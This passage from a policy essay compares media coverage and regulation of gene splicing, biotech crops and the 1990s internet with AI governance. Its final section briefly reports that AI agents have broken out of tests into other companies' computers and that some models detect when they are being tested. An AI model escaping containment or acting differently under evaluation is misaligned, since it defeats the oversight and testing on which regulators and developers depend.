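The NIH then relaxed its rules as researchers gained experience. In December 1978 it added 14 members to its advisory committee, six of whom were not biologists. In January 1980 it lowered the physical containment requirements for some experiments with the weakened *E. coli* strain used in about 80% of studies (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

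Berg's group asked for a short pause and a meeting, which was a reasonable response to a hazard nobody had measured, even though the feared epidemics never came. The more dramatic claims, about monsters and doomsday, were exaggerated and led to no permanent law. Berg later thought that the early caution had helped the technology succeed.

### What the alarm left out

The alarm about escaping bacteria left almost no attention for who would own the new organisms or how they would affect farming. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in 1974, while the moratorium was in force. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that companies could patent living products of biotechnology. TIME had written of doomsday in 1977, but in 1981 its *Shaping Life In the Lab* described gene splicing as an alchemy that might produce cancer drugs, self-fertilizing crops and a new "green revolution".

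In *Biotechnology and the American Media*, Nisbet and Lewenstein (2002) analyzed coverage in the *New York Times* and *Newsweek* from 1970 to 1999 and compared it with the course of policy. They found that the coverage was mostly positive and stressed scientific progress and economic benefits, with controversy becoming prominent only late in the period. The frightening headlines of 1975 were therefore not typical of what American readers saw in most years.

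Other researchers have found more negative coverage, though the tone depends partly on how the technology is used. Marks et al. (2007), in *Mass media framing of biotechnology*, studied 12 years of American and British newspaper coverage and found it was more negative about biotechnology in farming than in medicine. *The coverage of cultured meat in the US and UK traditional media* reviews research on several new technologies and reports that some scholars have found a persistent bias toward bad news and others a bias toward benefits.

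The most detailed study of the debate over agricultural biotechnology is *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate* by Nisbet and Huge (2006). They collected every substantial article on plant biotechnology in the *New York Times* and *Washington Post* from 1978 to 2004, 767 in all. They scored each article on nine frames, giving a 2 if the frame dominated the article, 1 if it was present and 0 if it was absent.

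The two papers published one article in 1978 and no more until 1983. They published 26 in 1986 and 31 in 1987, then fewer than 20 a year for most of the 1990s. This pattern of long neglect and brief peaks fits Downs's issue-attention cycle.

The most important American decisions came in the quiet years. In 1986 the Reagan administration, partly to prevent Congress from writing a law specific to biotechnology, divided the field among three existing agencies and created no new regulation. The agencies were to judge a product by its characteristics, not by how it was made. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a genetically engineered hormone for dairy cows in 1993, it ruled that it could not refuse approval or require a label because of economic and social effects. The agency therefore would not consider a farmer's fear that the hormone would help large dairies drive out small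 ones.

Nisbet and Huge found that articles usually used technical frames. In the 1980s the regulation frame averaged 1.48 out of 2, while ethics averaged 0.02. The patent and ownership frame did not rise above 0.24 in any period, although patents were a major reason companies invested. Reporters' specialties help explain this. Science writers and then business writers wrote most of the articles, and political reporters wrote only about 12% even at the peak of coverage.

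That peak came in 2000. Larry Bohlen, an environmental campaigner, suspected that StarLink, a modified corn that regulators had approved only for animals, was getting into human food. He sent taco shells to a laboratory, and when it found traces of StarLink, he gave the story to a *Washington Post* reporter. Companies recalled millions of boxes of food. Aventis, which developed StarLink, dismissed the heads of its crop division. In December, news reports revealed that the Environmental Protection Agency had known about the contamination since 1997. Even so, the two papers gave the subject only modest coverage that year.

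| Topic | Articles in 2000 |
|---|---|
| Presidential election | More than 1,000 |
| Microsoft antitrust case | 702 |
| Human Genome Project | 324 |
| Napster | 221 |
| Y2K computer bug | 196 |
| Plant biotechnology | 155 |
| Nanotechnology | 33 |

StarLink badly hurt the industry but hardly changed federal policy. A disputed presidential election occupied political reporters that autumn, and Congressman Dennis Kucinich's bills to require labels and more testing failed every year. Nisbet and Huge conclude that technical language and a small circle of participants protected the industry from wider debate.

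If critics of dramatic language about AI got the sober, technical coverage they want, some risks might get less attention instead of more, because nobody outside the agencies and companies would notice the decisions. But Nisbet and Huge can't show that livelier reporting would have changed the rules. An expert committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in 2016 that modified foods on the market were no riskier to eat than others, so regulators were probably right about food safety, the question they chose to ask. The same committee called weeds that had evolved herbicide resistance a major problem in farming. Regulators had given much less thought to slow, economically driven effects like that one.

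The Human Genome Project received the opposite treatment. In June 2000 President Clinton announced a nearly complete map of human genes and said that people were "learning the language in which God created life". Reporters covered two rival teams of scientists like opponents in a sports final. Nisbet and Huge think this excitement helped win public money for the research. Lawmakers were slower to address the risk that employers and health insurers would turn people away because of their genes. Members of Congress proposed a law in 1995, and Clinton banned such discrimination in federal jobs in 2000, but Congress did not pass a law covering private employers and insurers until 2008.

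### Europe stops approving crops

European governments had the same scientific evidence but acted very differently. From late 1998 the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops, and it began to develop an elaborate system for labeling and tracing modified products. Several governments refused to approve anything new until stricter rules were in place. This blocked many American exports, although no law declared a ban.

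Europeans had included consumer, labor and environmental groups in these decisions from early on, and they treated genetic modification as a process with social effects of its own. Later events reinforced this approach. In 1998 Prince Charles declared his opposition, and a British scientist said on television that rats fed modified potatoes had become ill. French farmers protested in 1999. Britain had also just been through the mad cow disease crisis, in which ministers had told people for years that beef was safe.

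News coverage also differed. When attention rose, German journalists turned to ethics, British journalists to public debate, and leading American journalists to science and economics, according to a study summarized in the newsletter of ISAAA, a nonprofit that promotes biotech crops. It is hard to say whether journalists in each country led or followed.

The halt lasted until 2004, when the EU approved a few products and left about thirty waiting. The United States had challenged the halt at the World Trade Organization in 2003. President George W. Bush urged Europeans to drop their opposition "for the sake of a continent threatened by famine", meaning Africa. The appeal to famine was a poor description of what American companies were selling, which was mainly corn, soy and cotton that made farming cheaper for large growers. Golden Rice, a variety meant to prevent vitamin A deficiency, was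 still a research project.

European policy also missed some social effects, even though Europeans took social questions seriously. Its rules treated every modified plant as suspect, so a disease-resistant crop for poor farmers faced the same delays as a herbicide-tolerant soybean for rich ones. Large companies could best afford those delays, and only they could easily satisfy the rules.

### The information superhighway

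In the early 1990s Vice President Al Gore made "information superhighway" the standard name for the coming network of computers, telephones and televisions. He told an international meeting in Buenos Aires in 1994 that the network would bring "a new Athenian Age of democracy". The highway comparison worked well because Americans knew that the government had built the interstates and that they had changed the country. Bill Gates made a more specific prediction in the late 1990s, that newspapers and magazines would be finished by 2000. Meckel (2001) recalled his forecast and noted that people predict the death of older media whenever a new medium appears. American newspapers did lose most of their advertising and more than half of their newsroom jobs, but mainly after 2005.

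German journalists were just as hopeful as American politicians. In *Between online heaven and cyberhell* (2001), Rössler analyzed how German news magazines covered the internet from 1995 to 1998. The magazines strongly tended to judge it favorably, mostly with euphoric or economically optimistic arguments, and expected it to set individuals free. Internet users' views of the medium reflected only part of this framing. This is a reason not to assume that readers adopt whatever frame the news supplies, though news magazines were only one influence on users' opinions.

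The largest American law of the period was the Telecommunications Act of 1996, the first overhaul of communications law in 62 years. The House passed it 414–16 and the Senate 91–5. President Clinton said at the signing that the country's laws would catch up with its future. The act's supporters expected telephone and cable companies to enter each other's markets and lower their prices.

Most of the act dealt with telephones, cable and broadcasting rather than the internet, and companies in those industries had been lobbying for many of its provisions since the breakup of AT&T in the 1980s. Talk of a superhighway made their old commercial dispute seem to serve a larger purpose. Some results were good, such as discounts that helped schools and libraries get online. But the act also removed the national limit of 40 radio stations per company, and within about six years Clear Channel owned more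 than 1,200. The seven regional telephone companies, which were supposed to compete, had merged into three by the end of 2006.

### The cyberporn panic

The act also contained the first federal attempt to censor the internet. In February 1995 Senator James Exon, a Nebraska Democrat, proposed the Communications Decency Act to make it a crime to send indecent material to minors online. On June 14 the Senate voted 84–16 to add a version of it to the telecommunications bill. Senator Patrick Leahy had wanted the government to study the problem first.

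Two weeks later, the *Georgetown Law Journal* published *Marketing Pornography on the Information Superhighway* by Marty Rimm, an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University. The journal's editors, who were law students, did not send the paper to outside experts for review. Rimm's team had looked at 917,410 sexually explicit pictures, stories and film clips. TIME got early access to the study and made "Cyberporn" its cover story for July 3, with a picture of a horrified child lit by a screen.

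The best-known figure in the story was 83.5%, the share of pictures that were pornographic in the discussion groups used for storing pictures on Usenet, a system of message boards. On June 26, as the magazine reached newsstands, Senator Charles Grassley of Iowa told the Senate that 83.5% of *all* the computerized photographs on the internet were pornographic.

TIME's own article contained the figures needed to correct him. Pornographic picture files made up about 3% of Usenet messages, and Usenet made up about 11.5% of internet traffic. Multiplying the two gives roughly 0.3%. This estimate is crude because one figure counts messages and the other counts traffic, but it is far below 83.5%.

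Donna Hoffman and Thomas Novak, marketing professors at Vanderbilt University, published a detailed critique online within days. They pointed out that most of Rimm's 917,410 items came from private adult bulletin boards that customers dialed into and usually paid for, and that a child with an ordinary internet connection could not easily reach them. TIME reported the criticism three weeks after its cover story.

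The Senate had already voted before the study appeared, so the study can't have caused the law, as is sometimes claimed. It did help the law's supporters while the House and Senate were negotiating the final text. The House had preferred another approach, voting 420–4 in August for an amendment by Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden that protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users posted, so that they could remove offensive material without legal risk. Negotiators put both measures into the final bill, which Clinton signed on February 8, 1996. Anyone who knowingly showed "patently offensive" material to minors online could get two years in prison.

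On the same day, John Perry Barlow, who had helped found a digital rights group, published *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*. "You have no sovereignty where we gather," he told the governments of the world. Barlow and Exon both saw the internet as a new realm beyond existing rules, but Exon wanted to police it and Barlow wanted governments to leave it alone.

In June 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the law's main provisions in *Reno v. ACLU*. Justice John Paul Stevens accepted that the government had an interest in protecting children, but found that the law would suppress a great deal of speech that adults had a right to and threatened to "torch a large segment of the Internet community". He also noted that Congress had added the provisions after hearings had ended or during floor debate. Congress had acted in a hurry, and the law never took effect as its sponsors intended.

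The worry behind the law was reasonable, even though the statistics were terrible. Children could find pornography online, and far more of them could ten years later. Congress passed a narrower law in 1998, which the courts also blocked. In 2025, 28 years after *Reno*, the Court let Texas require websites with a lot of pornography to check users' ages. The most important part of the 1996 act has been the Cox–Wyden amendment, now known as Section 230, which attracted little public attention at the time. It made large sites built on users' posts possible, but has also made it hard to sue them over harm to children.

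### Privacy waits

While the courts were dealing with online pornography, companies were learning to collect information about visitors to their websites. In July 1997 the White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, written under Clinton's adviser Ira Magaziner. Its first principle was that "the private sector should lead". It supported industry's efforts to protect privacy through its own codes, and said the government would reconsider if those efforts failed.

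In 1998 the FTC surveyed about 1,400 websites and found that more than 85% collected personal information, while only 14% told visitors anything about what they did with it. That October, Congress passed a law requiring websites to get parents' consent before collecting data from children under 13.

By 2000 most sites had some kind of privacy notice, but only 20% of sites in a random sample at least partly met all four of the FTC's standards: telling people what data a site collects, giving them a choice about its use, letting them see it, and keeping it secure. That May the commissioners voted 3–2 to ask Congress for a law, but Congress never passed it. Industry opposed it, and in October 2001 the new FTC chairman, Timothy Muris, said the agency would enforce existing laws instead. By then the September 11 attacks had made government access to data look more urgent than limits on companies.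 In 2025 Senator Blackburn still cited the lack of federal privacy protection as a reason not to override state AI laws.

Europe adopted a general data protection law in October 1995, a few months after the cyberporn cover. The law grew out of national laws from the 1970s and 1980s about government and company databases, and excitement about the internet had almost no influence on it. Privacy officials could use their existing offices and laws to regulate websites.

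The panic over online pornography did not clearly crowd out privacy in the United States. The one privacy law Congress passed was about children, and fear of what the internet did to children probably helped it pass. The administration's confidence that a new medium would do best with few rules harmed privacy much more. Officials who thought of the internet as a highway could see a privacy law as an obstacle.

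### What the cases have in common

In both cases, lawmakers talked much more than they legislated, and the rules that lasted were seldom the ones alarmed people had demanded. Kennedy's licensing commission and Exon's decency law both failed, while the NIH guidelines, the division of work among three agencies and Section 230 shaped the following decades. But Congress can act quickly on a frightening technology. In December 2015 it added a clause to a spending bill that stopped the FDA from considering applications to alter human embryos' genes. Spivak and colleagues object that this cut short a national conversation scientists had only just begun.

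For both technologies, the first definition of the problem was very hard to change. Scientists at Asilomar defined the risk of genetic engineering as laboratory accidents. American regulators later narrowed the risk of modified crops to short-term effects on health and the environment. The White House defined online privacy as a problem for industry to solve. People who wanted to talk about ownership, small farms or surveillance then had to show that their subject belonged on the agenda.

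The neglected risks mostly developed slowly and came from activities that made money for somebody. They had no equivalent of an escaped bacterium or a horrified child on a magazine cover. Hopeful language drew attention away from them at least as much as fearful language did, since biotechnology received the least scrutiny in years when investors were enthusiastic. This suggests that AI policy could neglect effects on wages, market power and the everyday use of personal data, which also develop slowly and come from profitable activities.

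Biotechnology and the internet are two famous cases from one country, with Europe for comparison, and this section could have used others. Nuclear power, for example, had accidents that justified much of the alarm about it. Governments agreed to a binding treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals in 1987, a little over two years after scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

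Governments had time to respond to biotechnology. Insulin made by bacteria went on sale nine years after the first gene-splicing experiments in 1973, and farmers didn't plant modified crops widely until the mid-1990s. The NIH took 16 months to write its guidelines, a small part of that period. AI companies can release several generations of models in 16 months, so a rule fitted to the newest model when drafting begins may be out of date when it takes effect. The internet spread faster than biotechnology, but the share of American adults online still took about five years to rise from one in seven to half.

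Governments also had different people to persuade. In 1975 most scientists working with recombinant DNA were at universities and depended on one agency, the NIH, for their money, so the NIH could enforce guidelines that were not laws. A few rich companies build the most advanced AI with private money, so no agency can pressure them by withdrawing grants. However, a government can inspect five companies more easily than hundreds of laboratories or millions of websites, and the late-2026 bills that would put testers in or around the leading companies depend on this. That advantage would shrink if many more groups could build equally strong models.

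Insiders raised the warnings about both biotechnology and AI, but Berg and his colleagues stopped their work before asking for rules. The heads of the leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction and kept building AI. Critics take this as proof that the warnings are advertising. It could also mean that each company expects its rivals to continue if it stops, a problem that Berg's group mostly avoided because researchers everywhere respected the moratorium. The scientists of 1974 also had commercial interests, as Stanford's patent application shows. The warnings most like Berg's come from people like Coxon, who gave up his shares in Anthropic, but a person who quits can't stop the work.

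The evidence has also moved in different directions. By 1977 several of the people who had raised the alarm about recombinant DNA were saying that it was safer than they had feared, and experiments supported them. The news about AI has been less reassuring. Since the 2023 warnings, AI agents have broken out of tests and into other companies' computers. Someone who cites Asilomar to argue that fear of AI will also fade is assuming that the evidence will turn out the same way.

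Such reassurance would also be harder to get about AI. Once researchers had shown that a weakened strain of *E. coli* could hardly survive outside the laboratory, every laboratory could order the same strain and rely on the result. Test results for one AI model are much less informative about the next, which may have abilities the first lacked, and some models can detect that they are being tested. The NIH could relax its rules as reassuring results accumulated, while an AI regulator would have to start testing again with each new model.
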